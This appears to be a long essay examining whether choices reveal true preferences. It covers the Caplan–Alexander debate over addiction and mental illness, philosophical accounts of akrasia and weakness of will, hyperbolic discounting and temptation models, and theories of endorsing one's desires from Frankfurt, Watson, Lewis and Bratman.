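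The payments are good evidence of what a drinker is able to do. If a man gives up drink for a modest sum, then "I can't stop" was not literally true of him, at least while the payments lasted. But "preference" in the second premise means only that he drank instead of doing something else. The conclusion suggests something stronger, that he has ranked alcohol above his family and is content with that ranking. The payments don't support this stronger claim, because a man who has wanted to stop for years might take the money as welcome help, a man who loves drinking might treat it as wages for an unpleasant job, and both would stay sober.

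The daughter's case has the same gap. She would probably accept £1,000 to stay at home next Sunday, and so would the busy mother and the woman with the settled taste. The offer would show that all three could make fewer visits, which none of them had denied.

### Itches, urges and goals

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, first replied in 2015, in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*. He described two people who call in sick, fail to concentrate and lie in bed. Alice has been diagnosed with depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), while Bob is a marathon-running executive who has flu this week. Under Caplan's theory, Alice has unusual preferences and Bob faces a constraint, although they are doing the same things. Alexander also described a man who attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges after one very bad day, and is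 so ashamed that he attempts suicide. If this man's regret is a performance to win sympathy, it is far out of proportion to the consequences he would have faced for one night's drinking.

Caplan, in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, answered that flu reduces both ability and desire. When he tried lifting weights while ill, he could lift less and also felt less like lifting. On whether drinkers are sincere, he compared them to people who say "I can't come" to a party when they mean that they don't want to. The excuse is so convenient that they use it without checking whether it is true. This is plausible for party guests and for some drinkers, but it does little to explain why a drinker would attend meetings for three years.

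Alexander returned to the argument in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020). He wrote that people who complain of flu aren't complaining about how much they can lift, and that the test gives absurd results for other physical illnesses. He once had a form of shingles that made him itch intensely without a visible rash. He would have stopped scratching if someone had threatened to shoot him for it, so by Caplan's test he merely had a new preference for scratching. He thought he could also suppress a cough at gunpoint, which would make a chest infection a preference for coughing. People with migraine lie in dark rooms and groan, but they would go to a loud, bright party to avoid being killed.

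Caplan accepted that most depressed people don't want to be depressed. He called this a meta-preference, a preference about one's preferences, which philosophers call a second-order desire. He argued that wishing for different preferences doesn't make a person's existing ones a disease. He suspected that most gay teenagers would take a pill that made them straight, and asked whether that showed they were sick.

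Alexander thought the idea of a meta-preference was useful but objected to using one word for both the wants people endorse and the wants they don't. He proposed calling the first "goals" and the second "urges". Suppose a machine gave Caplan an urge to slap himself in the face, so strong that in practice he never managed to resist it. He wouldn't enjoy the slapping or think it sensible, and he would lose his job and his friends over it. He would want to destroy the machine, and nobody would tell him that the slapping was a valid preference.

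Alexander used a simple model based on research into lampreys to show how urges can win. In the model, different parts of the brain bid for different actions, and the strongest bid wins. He gave an imaginary Caplan a wish of strength 100 to work hard and look after his family, then added and removed pressures.

| What has changed | Strength of staying sober | Strength of drinking | What he does |
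|---|---|---|---|
| He has no risk factors for alcoholism | 100 | 0 | Stays sober |
| He acquires risk genes and crippling anxiety | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes naltrexone and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| He has therapy, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| He pledges $20,000 and reads a book on self-control | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

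Naltrexone, a drug for alcoholism, takes 20 off the urge to drink. His new friends at Alcoholics Anonymous add 20 to sobriety, thinking vividly about his family in therapy adds 10, and the boss's threat adds 20. The book adds 20, and so does the pledge, a commitment device by which he penalises his own later choices. He hands over $20,000 and gets it back only if he stays sober for a year. Together, these are just enough to keep him sober. After his friend's death, grief adds 20 to drinking, and leaving the meetings takes 20 from sobriety.

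This man has wanted to look after his family throughout, while the help and pressure around him changed. Someone who inferred his preferences from his behaviour would wrongly conclude that he came to prefer drink, then sobriety, then drink again. His sober period also depends on a margin of only 10, yet it could last for years and look from outside like the sobriety of a man who never cared for alcohol.

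The model also explains why the Gun-to-the-Head Test reveals so little. In another example, Alexander gives the fear of death a strength of 9,999. Adding that to sobriety would keep the man sober in every row of the table. The test would give the same result for a man who needs one more supportive friend to stay sober and a man whose urge to drink is twice as strong as his reasons not to. Alexander's point is that the drinker has to decide without the gun's 9,999 points.

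His arithmetic can't identify the man's goals either. If the man fully endorsed drinking and experienced his wish for sobriety as nagging left over from a strict childhood, the numbers and his behaviour could be exactly the same. Caplan could accept the whole table and read it as a man with a strong taste for alcohol responding sensibly to changing incentives. How the pressures arose is better evidence for Alexander's reading. The man went to the doctor and pledged the money himself, which would be odd if he were content to drink. His boss's threat isn't evidence of this kind, because the man didn't ask for it.

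Caplan doubts that many people have this sort of inner conflict. He argues that if they did, stickK, a website that offers commitment contracts, would be a technology giant and not a "rounding error". Alexander had already answered a version of this argument in 2009. The urges that determine whether someone drinks also affect whether he signs up for a scheme to stop him drinking, so we should expect few people to sign up even if many are in conflict. Low demand for stickK is therefore weak evidence for either side.

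Alexander also conceded that an unendorsed urge is not always a disease. A gay man in a strict religious community may wish he were straight, and a woman of normal weight may wish her ordinary hunger were weaker so that she could be as thin as a model. Alexander's distinction therefore can't serve as a test for illness, but it is better at separating wants that people endorse from wants they would gladly lose.

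The two men later argued again when Caplan claimed that Alexander had to either call all mental illnesses preferences or call homosexuality a disease. Alexander rejected both options in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, on his newer blog Astral Codex Ten, and gave four arguments against the distinction between preferences and constraints. One repeated the migraine case. Another was that preferences shade into constraints. He can normally run about 5 km, and imagines a demon that repeatedly threatens to kill him unless he runs further. He manages 6 km, then 7 km, then 7.1 km when the demon also threatens his family and offers him $1 million, but he can't reach 7.2 km. The same exhaustion was stopping him at both 7.1 km and 7.2 km, so it would be strange to say that he merely preferred not to run the first distance but was unable to run the second.

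His third argument was that most illnesses, physical or mental, involve both preferences and constraints. Cancer patients who feel too sick to eat could probably get some food down at gunpoint, but people with depression can't improve their memory that way and people having a panic attack can't slow their hearts. His fourth was that the threat sometimes fails, as when a psychotic man keeps attacking police officers who have warned they will shoot. Alexander wrote that if Caplan called this a preference too, no behaviour could count against his theory. That is true, but Caplan doesn't have to call it a preference. His original test would class the man as probably unable to stop, which would make the illness a constraint.

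Alexander's most useful point in this exchange is that feelings can be constraints. A person with an itch can choose whether to scratch but can't choose whether not scratching will be unpleasant, and no threat would change that. By Caplan's own test, the unpleasantness is a constraint. Similarly, the daughter would skip a Sunday for £1,000, but no sum would enable her to stop feeling guilty about it just by deciding to. Under the test, her visits are a choice and her guilt is a constraint, and that guilt is a large part of why she chooses four visits.

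Alexander admits that this argument would make every taste a constraint, since someone who prefers Pepsi to Coke can't stop preferring it at gunpoint either. He thinks "preference" is the natural word when a want is easy to satisfy, socially normal and ego-syntonic, meaning that the person is happy to have it, as with his liking for pizza. At the other extreme is Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition that can make people so hungry that they break into locked refrigerators. Threatening to shoot someone would not reveal whether a want is ego-syntonic, since people can resist wants they approve of as well as wants they hate.

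### The Cynic and the Naive

Alexander had considered the underlying disagreement in 2009, when, writing as Yvain, he compared two theories of akrasia, which means acting freely against one's own judgement of what is best. On what he called the Naive Theory, the drinker really wants to stop, but an unconscious force takes control of his actions. On the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to drink, but his conscious mind makes him believe otherwise because that belief makes a better impression on other people.

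*Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* argues that these theories describe the same facts. In both, the man's conscious mind sincerely disapproves of drinking and his unconscious mind makes him drink. They differ only in which mind they treat as the real person. The Naive choose the conscious mind and want the unconscious one to stop interfering with his actions, while the Cynics choose the unconscious mind and want the conscious one to stop sending false signals.

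The equivalence depends on the drinker being sincere. If he were simply lying, his regret ought to disappear when nobody was watching. Alexander gives some evidence that akrasia isn't usually like that: he had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters who eat cupcakes alone tend to feel guilty. A Cynic can reply that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, and Caplan came close to this when he said that drinkers don't experience their excuse as deception. After that reply, it is hard to think of anything a drinker could do or feel that would fit only one of the theories. Their predictions might still differ, since a Cynic could expect the regret to fade if the drinker moved somewhere that nobody minded drinking. But a Cynic could also accept that the regret might outlast its original cause, and a Naive theorist could accept that a man's sincere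 values came from his neighbours.

To show why the choice matters, Alexander described a wealthy liberal who belongs to several environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation. But she drives a large car that burns a lot of petrol, and is usually too lazy to sort her recycling. A Cynic would say that she doesn't really care about the environment, and might discount her support for the tax. Someone who held the Naive Theory would say that she does, and might see the tax as a way to help her act on it. Alexander preferred the Naive Theory because only conscious minds can reason and take account of morality. That is a reason to give her conscious views more authority, and a longer record of her driving wouldn't affect its strength.

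## Akrasia: acting against one's own judgement

If the environmentalist with the large car sincerely thinks that she ought to burn less petrol, and nobody makes her drive, then her driving is akratic. The English philosopher R. M. Hare denied that both conditions could hold. He held that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is telling herself to do it, and will do it if she can. On his view, either the environmentalist is unable to stop driving, or by "ought" she means only that other people would disapprove of her car. If he is right, we can infer people's moral principles from their conduct, much as economists infer preferences from purchases.

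The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that people can give in to temptation without losing control of themselves, and that they often do so "with calm and even with finesse." He imagined a college dinner at which the ice cream is divided into one segment per guest, and he helps himself to two. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the ice cream or wolf it down.

### Davidson's three principles

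Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, was certain that akratic actions happen, and in 1970 he tried to explain why they seem impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his puzzle, which comes from three principles that all seem true:

1. If a person wants to do A more than B and believes she is free to do either, she will do A if she intentionally does either of them.
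2. If she judges that A is better than B, she wants to do A more than B.
3. People sometimes intentionally do B while believing that they could do A and judging that, all things considered, A would be better.

The first two principles together seem to rule out akrasia. If judging A better makes her want it more, and wanting it more makes her do it, she can never freely do B while judging A better.

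Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". A detective can think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, the environmentalist can judge that everything she has considered favours the bus without concluding outright that the bus is better. The first two principles apply to outright conclusions, but an akratic person acts only against her judgement about everything she has considered, so all three principles can be true.

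According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she instead bases her outright conclusion that driving is best on only some of the considerations, such as comfort, and acts on that conclusion. She doesn't contradict herself, but she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the available reasons. He concluded that akrasia is possible but always irrational.

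The main objection is that people also seem to act against their outright conclusions. The philosopher Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Davidson would have to say that Sam hasn't concluded that abstaining is better. But the only evidence for this is that Sam is drinking, and if that is enough evidence, Davidson is inferring judgements from behaviour just as Hare did.

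It seems better to give up the second principle. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued that how strongly a person wants something may not match how highly she rates it, particularly when the reward is close. This makes Sam easy to understand, but it raises another problem. If someone's wants differed so much from her judgement that her own action horrified her, we might doubt that she was acting freely, and her action would look more like compulsion than akrasia.

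Other critics deny that akrasia is always irrational. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who believes she should finish a chemistry doctorate that makes her restless and sad and doesn't suit her talents. If she leaves on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what most of her reasons support. Defenders of Davidson can answer that her reasoning was still faulty, because she ignored her own conclusion. Even so, Huck's action seems a better guide to his values than his judgement, so an akratic action isn't necessarily out of character.

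### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton thinks that weakness of will and akrasia are different failings. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, describes a man who is convinced by every argument for giving up meat, but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to and never will. He acts against his judgement whenever he eats a steak, so on the traditional account he is weak-willed. Holton thinks he isn't, because he has never resolved to stop. He would be weak-willed if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and kept giving in.

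Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later, and weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of those desires. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it is like, and gives up after one terrible day does not show weakness of will, because giving up is reasonable.

The accounts can also conflict in the other direction. A smoker who has resolved to stop may think, when a friend offers her a cigarette, that one more can't hurt and that next week would be a better time. If she smokes it, she is acting on her judgement at that moment, so she isn't akratic, but she has broken her resolution by giving in to the kind of thinking it was meant to guard against. An observer who asked her at that moment what she thought best would find no conflict between her answer and her action.

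Holton at first claimed that ordinary speakers use "weakness of will" to mean only the breaking of resolutions, but he withdrew the claim after testing it. May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, gave each of 97 people one of four stories and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the character showed weakness of will. Agreement averaged 5.57 for a dieter who ate doughnuts against both his judgement and his resolution. It averaged 4.29 for a Victorian wife who began an affair that she had planned but thought wrong, and 4.19 for a boy who decided against his better judgement to play in a football match, then lost his nerve and missed it. It averaged 3.08 for a woman who had an affair without violating either a judgement or a resolution.

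In a second experiment, with 274 people and four more closely matched stories about skydiving, the same kinds of case scored highest and lowest, but scores were lower throughout. In a third, people saw more weakness of will in a man who abandoned his evening's reading to pick fights than in one who abandoned it for a film. May and Holton concluded that the ordinary idea of weakness of will has no strict definition, and that people apply it more readily when someone acts against a judgement, breaks a resolution or behaves badly. Their surveys don't show which failing matters more. But an observer needs different evidence for akrasia, which depends on what the person thinks now, than for a broken resolution, which depends on what she decided earlier.

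### Five now or ten later

George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, explained why people's preferences so often change just as a temptation arrives. On his account, the value of a reward falls with delay according to the formula

V = A/(1 + kD)

where V is its present value, A is its size, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. The curve is a hyperbola, so economists call this hyperbolic discounting.

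Suppose k = 1 per day and someone can have either a reward of 5 or a reward of 10 that comes three days later. Ten days before the smaller reward is available, it is worth 5/(1 + 10), or about 0.45, to her, and the larger is worth 10/(1 + 13), or about 0.71, so she plans to wait. Once the smaller reward is available, it is worth 5 and the larger is worth 10/(1 + 3), or 2.5, so she takes the smaller.

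| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

Her preference changes two days before the smaller reward arrives. Impatience alone wouldn't cause this. If each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, as in the standard economic model, the ratio between the two values would stay constant and she would never change her mind. *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory* (Ostapiuk, 2022) gives a familiar example. Most people would rather have $105 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but nearly everyone would take $100 today over $105 tomorrow.

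The formula doesn't show which preference deserves more authority. Schelling illustrated this problem with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost his leg, and he begs the crew not to let the blacksmith burn the stump closed. They hold him down, and afterwards he seems glad to be alive. Schelling pointed out that Ahab's later gratitude doesn't settle the question, because by then he is no longer in pain. He said he didn't know how to compare an hour of extreme pain with a life.

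Ostapiuk thinks intentions can settle such conflicts, because people form intentions by reasoning about what they want in the long term. This fits the smoker who has thought carefully about stopping, but it works less well when a person forms an intention mainly because she doesn't trust herself to keep the intention she would prefer.

### A truce between selves

A review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the American writer John Cheever as an example. In the morning he plans a productive evening, but for part of the afternoon he prefers a drink. After enough of these afternoons he sees that he is defeating his own plans, and he needs some way to get through the hours when his preference is reversed.

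Ainslie's solution is to treat a person as a series of selves over time who have to bargain with each other. Today's self can't make a contract with tomorrow's, but tomorrow's self will remember what today's did and take it as a sign of what to expect. If Cheever drinks this afternoon, he has less reason to believe that he will hold out tomorrow, so he may come to see this one drink as deciding whether he drinks on a whole series of afternoons.

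Suppose the choice above between 5 and 10 comes up every ten days. A day before the smaller reward arrives, the person values it at 2.5 and the larger one at 2, so she means to take the smaller one. But if she believes she will make the same choice the next three times, she compares four smaller rewards, worth about 3.30 to her, with four larger ones, worth about 3.35, and decides to wait. Deciding early makes this much easier, because once the smaller reward is in front of her, she would wait only if she believed that about 200 later choices, or more than five years of them, depended on this one.

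A personal rule such as "no drinking before six" turns single choices into a series by making clear what counts as a lapse. The rule need not match what the person wants at any time. For example, a man might want no wine in the morning and six glasses in the evening. He has tried a rule of no wine at all, but it never lasted past dinner, so he now allows himself exactly two glasses. He still prefers none each morning, and each evening he would most like to have six that night and go back to two the next day. He stops at two because he expects a third glass to end the rule.

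Two glasses is therefore a compromise that none of his selves prefers. He may keep to it for twenty years, and more exactly than a man who simply enjoys two glasses and could have a third at a wedding without worrying. He may also have chosen the number largely for convenience. Ainslie stresses that rules need bright lines, and "two glasses" is easier to enforce than "a moderate amount".

The man chose his rule deliberately and might defend it to his doctor, so it could be a considered trade-off. Whether it is depends on what he would choose if he could trust himself to keep any rule. If he would still have two glasses because he likes wine with dinner, the rule reflects what he wants. If he would have none, the rule is a compromise equilibrium, and Ostapiuk's suggestion to treat his intention as a guide to what he really wants would give the wrong answer.

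*"Eyes Open" Self Control* (Ainslie, 2012) explains self-control by the same process, without a separate faculty of will. It also accepts that a person's incentives don't determine a unique set of preferences. Two men who are equally impatient and equally fond of wine could settle at none, two or six glasses, depending on what each has come to expect of himself.

Holton has two objections to explaining willpower in this way. First, a smoker would have to believe that if she smokes this cigarette she will never give up, which is hard to believe when so many people stop only after several attempts. Second, keeping a resolution feels like a struggle, with a raised pulse and blood pressure, and not like one desire being stronger than another. He concludes that willpower is a separate faculty. The first objection holds for smokers with reasonable beliefs, though an exaggerated belief about the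 effect of one cigarette could still keep a smoker to her rule. The second is weaker, because resisting a desire could be unpleasant and tiring without a separate faculty.

### Salad, sandwich or burger

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built that unpleasantness into an economic model. Their agent's preferences don't change between morning and lunch. In the morning she chooses a menu, such as a restaurant, and at lunchtime she chooses a meal from it. She has a commitment ranking, u, which is how she ranks meals when she can fix her lunch in advance, and a temptation ranking, v, which measures how strongly each meal tempts her. A menu A is worth

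U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x is the meal she eats and y is the most tempting meal on the menu. She eats whatever has the highest total of u and v. If she turns down something more tempting, she pays a cost of self-control equal to the difference between the two meals in v.

Suppose her scores are as follows.

| Meal | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sandwich | 4 | 2 | 6 |
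| Burger | 1 | 3 | 4 |

She eats the sandwich every day because its total, 6, is the highest. It isn't first in either ranking, since the salad ranks highest on u and the burger on v. The full menu is worth 6 − 3 = 3, while a menu of salad alone is worth 5. She would therefore rather go to a restaurant that serves only salad, although she never orders salad when she could have the sandwich.

| Menu | What she eats | Cost of self-control | Value of the menu |
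|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 0 | 5 |
| Salad and sandwich | Sandwich | 0 | 4 |
| Salad, sandwich and burger | Sandwich | 1 | 3 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | 3 | 2 |

The burger makes her worse off even though she never eats it, because she has to resist it. Adding the sandwich to a menu of salad alone lowers the menu's value from 5 to 4, but adding it to salad and burger raises the value from 2 to 3, because it lets her avoid most of the strain of insisting on salad when a burger is available. Gul and Pesendorfer describe the choice at lunch as a compromise between what she would commit to and the cost of self-control.

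Whether choosing the sandwich is akratic depends on what her judgement takes into account. If she judges only the food, the salad is better and she acts against her judgement. If she also counts the strain of resisting the burger, the sandwich gives her 4 − 1 = 3 and the salad 5 − 3 = 2, so she does what is best all things considered. The sandwich is still a compromise, since she would rather have had no option but the salad.

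Someone who saw only her lunches couldn't detect any of this, because a woman with no temptations who scored salad 5, sandwich 6 and burger 4 would order the same meal as her from every menu. Their choices differ only in the morning, when the second woman has no reason to prefer the salad restaurant. Experiments on commitment and temptation look for such advance choices. But even a choice of restaurant needs interpreting. The first woman's commitment ranking is defined by what she chooses in advance, and she might choose salad because her family nags her about her weight. In that case, u would measure their pressure more than her own view of lunch.

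The model also assumes that only the most tempting item on the menu matters. As a result, combining two menus can never produce one that is worse than both. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini objected in 2008 that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Someone who wants to choose salad might find a burger and a cake equally hard to resist when each is the only alternative, but find it much harder to choose salad when both are on the menu. This could happen because temptations add up or because she can't predict which craving she will have. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged such cases and left them out to keep the model close to standard theory. The objection limits how exactly we can measure temptation from choices of menu, but it doesn't affect the sandwich example.

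### When lapses become a pattern

Akrasia requires a judgement to act against, but a compromise equilibrium can exist without one. The daughter may have no view about how many visits would be best. *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Holton's later book, notes his point that people often choose without judging any option best, because they are indifferent, can't compare the options or have no time to work it out. If the daughter had concluded that six visits were best and still made four, she would be akratic every month. If she had resolved in January to make six and was back to four by March because the drive was tedious, she would be weak-willed in Holton's sense as well. Her diary for April would show four visits in all these cases.

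Akrasia can also be steady without compromise. A smoker who thinks he should stop, but smokes as much as he likes, fully satisfies one of his desires. Gul and Pesendorfer call the extreme form of this "overwhelming temptation", in which resisting is so hard that the person always takes the most tempting option. Another smoker may settle at ten cigarettes a day because he craves one more at nine and feels disgusted with himself at eleven. If he also judges that he should smoke none, he is both akratic and in a compromise equilibrium.

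Repeated akrasia becomes a stable pattern only if the temptation keeps returning and the person still judges the act a mistake after each lapse. People often avoid the discomfort of a lapse by deciding that it was fine after all. The philosopher Alison McIntyre thinks this is usually worse than knowingly acting against one's judgement, and calls staying clear about one's reasons "a modest accomplishment". A smoker who decides that smoking is fine may smoke as much as before, but he is no longer akratic.

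Expectations can also keep lapses going. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, Ainslie (2016) describes how people learn to treat their present choices as tests of what they will do later. Someone who has failed many of these tests expects to fail again, so holding out today no longer seems to make later success more likely. In the earlier example, the person chose to wait only because she thought her next three choices depended on this one. If she expects to give in each time whatever she does now, she compares only 2.5 with 2 and takes the smaller reward, which confirms her expectation. Another person with the same preferences but more confidence would wait, and that would confirm hers. Either pattern could last for years, and the difference wouldn't show that the two people want different things.

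Philosophers disagree about whether addiction is akrasia of this repeated kind. Nick Heather thinks it is a special form in which people consistently act against both their present judgements and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden objects that addicts often take drugs out of habit, even when they no longer enjoy them, unlike someone who gives in to a treat. He adds that many try to stop with an effort that would be enough for most other tasks, so it seems wrong to call them weak-willed. Heather and Henden may be describing different people, or the same person at different stages. Someone who at first drinks against his judgement because he enjoys it may later drink the same amount mostly from habit.

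### Can choices alone reveal akrasia?

Traditional revealed preference theory excludes akrasia because, as Ostapiuk explains, it assumes that people choose what is best for them. Sandroni's *Akrasia, instincts and revealed preferences* (2011) extends the theory to cover one form of akratic choice, and claims to identify such choices "in terms of observable choice only". If this worked in general, an economist could identify people's akratic choices without asking them anything.

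Choices can show that a person isn't following a single fixed ranking. Suppose a man in an office kitchen takes fruit when the options are fruit and cake, but takes cake when there is also champagne. No fixed ranking of the three explains this, since adding champagne shouldn't change how he compares fruit with cake. One explanation is that the party atmosphere weakens his self-control and he eats the cake against his judgement. Another is that he infers from the champagne that it is a colleague's birthday, and thinks it would be unfriendly not to join in. His choices are the same in both cases, but only the first is akratic. To tell these explanations apart from choices alone, an economist has to assume in advance which choices express the man's judgement.

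The opposite mistake, overlooking akrasia, is harder to avoid. The more reliably someone gives in, the less evidence of akrasia his choices contain. A man who thinks he should always take the fruit but always takes the cake chooses consistently and satisfies the weak axiom, so a test that looks for inconsistency will classify him with people who love cake and have no regrets.

Sandroni's result can still be useful within the theory behind it. A theory of akratic choice that rules out some patterns of behaviour can be refuted, unlike the bare claim that people sometimes lapse. But Davidson's definition includes what the agent judges best, and a record of choices doesn't contain that judgement. An economist who identifies a lapse from the record has assumed what the agent judged best. It would often be easier to ask the man by the cake what he thinks he should be eating, and check whether he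 gives the same answer the next morning.

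## What it takes to endorse a preference

If the man by the cake thinks he should be eating fruit, and still thinks so the next morning, we know what he judges best. Philosophers disagree about whether that judgement determines which preference he endorses. Some think endorsement depends instead on what he wants to want, or on what he has decided to count as a reason.

### Wanting to want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in 1971, using two drug addicts as examples. Both crave the drug and take it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, has a competing desire not to take the drug, and wants that desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this last desire a second-order volition, meaning a desire about which desire should move one to act. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", may also have competing desires, but he doesn't care which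 of them moves him to act.

Wanting to have a desire is not enough for a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who would like to feel a craving for a drug to understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on that craving. The doctor therefore doesn't endorse taking the drug.

This account explains how the unwilling addict can lose to his own craving although nobody forces him to do anything. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, adds that a desire a person rejects gives him no reason to act. He imagines a father with a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt thinks this desire gives the father not even a weak reason to kill him, only the problem of what to do about it. Many philosophers would say that the father does have a weak reason, but that stronger ones outweigh it.

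It is less clear why a second-order desire should have this authority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. The addict's wish to be rid of his craving might come from vanity or fear. If this wish counts as his own view only because he approves of it, he seems to need a third-order desire, and then a fourth to support the third.

Frankfurt later answered that the regress can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning that he stands fully behind what moves him and has no wish to change it. He need not be enthusiastic, and in his lectures Frankfurt allows that people can accept their motives "in weary resignation". But this makes endorsement rather easy, since someone may stop objecting to a motive only because he is tired of fighting it.

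The lectures also distinguish endorsing a desire from caring about its object. A person may willingly act on a wish to flick away a crumb, but he wouldn't mind if the wish disappeared. If he cares about something, he wants to go on wanting it, and he will try to revive the desire if it fades. This distinction is useful for checking whether a preference is a value. If the daughter would be sorry to lose her sense of duty, she cares about what it requires of her, but if she would be glad to wake up without it, it is closer to a pressure.

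### Judging something good

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) proposed that a person values what she judges to be good or worthwhile, which can differ from what she desires. He describes a woman with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither thinks the act has some small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person does value what she desires, but she desires it more than she values it.

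Whether a want expresses a person's values depends on where the want comes from, not on its object. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because eating is pleasant. We can't tell which from the fact that she wants to eat, so even with a perfect list of a person's wants, we couldn't tell which of them express her values.

This lets Watson explain authority better than Frankfurt could. A judgement that something is good is an answer to the question of what to do, which a craving is not, however strong. A person can defend that judgement, or revise it when she hears a better argument.

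But people can judge something good without caring about it. Frankfurt points out that we reasonably take no interest in many things we recognise as valuable, because they don't fit into our lives. People can also fully endorse doing something that they don't judge best. In 1987 Watson accepted that his theory had tied valuing something too closely to judging it good. A person may throw himself into a silly, risky adventure without thinking it the best use of his time, and without feeling overpowered.

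### Imagination and policies

David Lewis, another American philosopher, kept the idea of second-order desire but added a way for people to be wrong about their values. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something really is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as we could. A man who values fame might imagine strangers photographing him in the supermarket every week and find that he no longer wants to want fame.

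The daughter could try this with eight visits a month. She would have to imagine the drives and the remarks about her job, but also her mother's pleasure and perhaps an easier relationship once the visits became ordinary. This is more informative than asking her opinion as she drives home on the motorway. But vivid imagining can create a desire. Someone who fully imagined the pleasure of heroin might begin to want to want it, and few people would say he had discovered something about his values. Lewis admitted that the exercise was difficult, and that people might still value different things afterwards.

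Michael Bratman looked to a person's plans to explain what that person endorses. A policy, in his sense, is an intention that covers many occasions, and some policies concern which desires to treat as reasons. A man with a quick temper might adopt a policy of giving no weight to his wish to get even. He still feels the wish but leaves it out when he decides what to do. Bratman thought such policies represent where a person stands because they connect his thoughts and actions over time.

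This account works well when judgement doesn't settle which option is better. Someone may think that a life centred on family and a life centred on work are equally good, and decide to give family more weight without believing that everyone should. The account also separates two versions of the drinker who allows himself two glasses of wine. Both have a policy about how much to drink, but only one has a policy that supports drinking. He treats his enjoyment of wine as a reason to drink, up to a limit. The other gives that enjoyment no weight, and permits two glasses only because he wouldn't keep to a stricter rule.

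People also adopt policies out of fear, which is a difficulty for Bratman's account. He required that a person be satisfied with the policy, meaning roughly that none of the person's other policies conflicts with it. A man who decided after one humiliation never to count his wish for company as a reason could easily meet that condition if he had arranged the rest of his life around that decision.

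### Huck Finn's conscience

Huckleberry Finn is a hard case for most of these accounts because he despises himself for failing to hand over Jim. On Watson's account, his values seem to favour betraying Jim. On Frankfurt's, his sympathy looks external to him, since he doesn't want it to move him. He also has no policy of treating it as a reason. Lewis's account can handle the case better, because Huck might well come to want his own sympathy if he fully imagined Jim's recapture.

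Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to the right thing. During their time on the river he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in. He can't state it as a principle because everyone he knows has taught him the opposite. Arpaly and the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued that an action reflects a person's self to the extent that it comes from deep beliefs and desires that fit well with the rest of the person's mind. Huck's sympathy can meet that standard even though he disapproves of feeling it.

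A deep and well-integrated grudge would meet that condition too, and a man might nurse one for decades while sincerely wishing he could forgive. Depth is also hard to establish without relying on behaviour, which brings back the problem of interpreting it. It seems best to say that Huck cares about Jim but does not endorse acting on that care. A person can then have a value he doesn't endorse, and asking him what he approves of may fail to reveal it. In the novel, Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides that in future he will do whatever comes handiest, a resolution that is a very poor guide to his values.

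### A harmless desire and a borrowed shame

Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no value in acting on them. Watson compares him with a celibate who sees some value in sex but thinks abstinence will give him a more fulfilling life. Giving up sex is a loss for the celibate, even if he gains more than he loses, but the other man doesn't think he is losing anything.

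Suppose the man's desires are harmless, and he rejects them only because adults frightened him as a child. By Frankfurt's standard they are still not truly his, as long as he firmly rejects them. Frankfurt holds that what matters is how a person now defines and manages himself, not how he came to be in that position. Watson's standard gives the same result if the man sincerely judges his desires to be evil. Lewis's exercise might help him, but only if his shame doesn't distort how he imagines a loving relationship.

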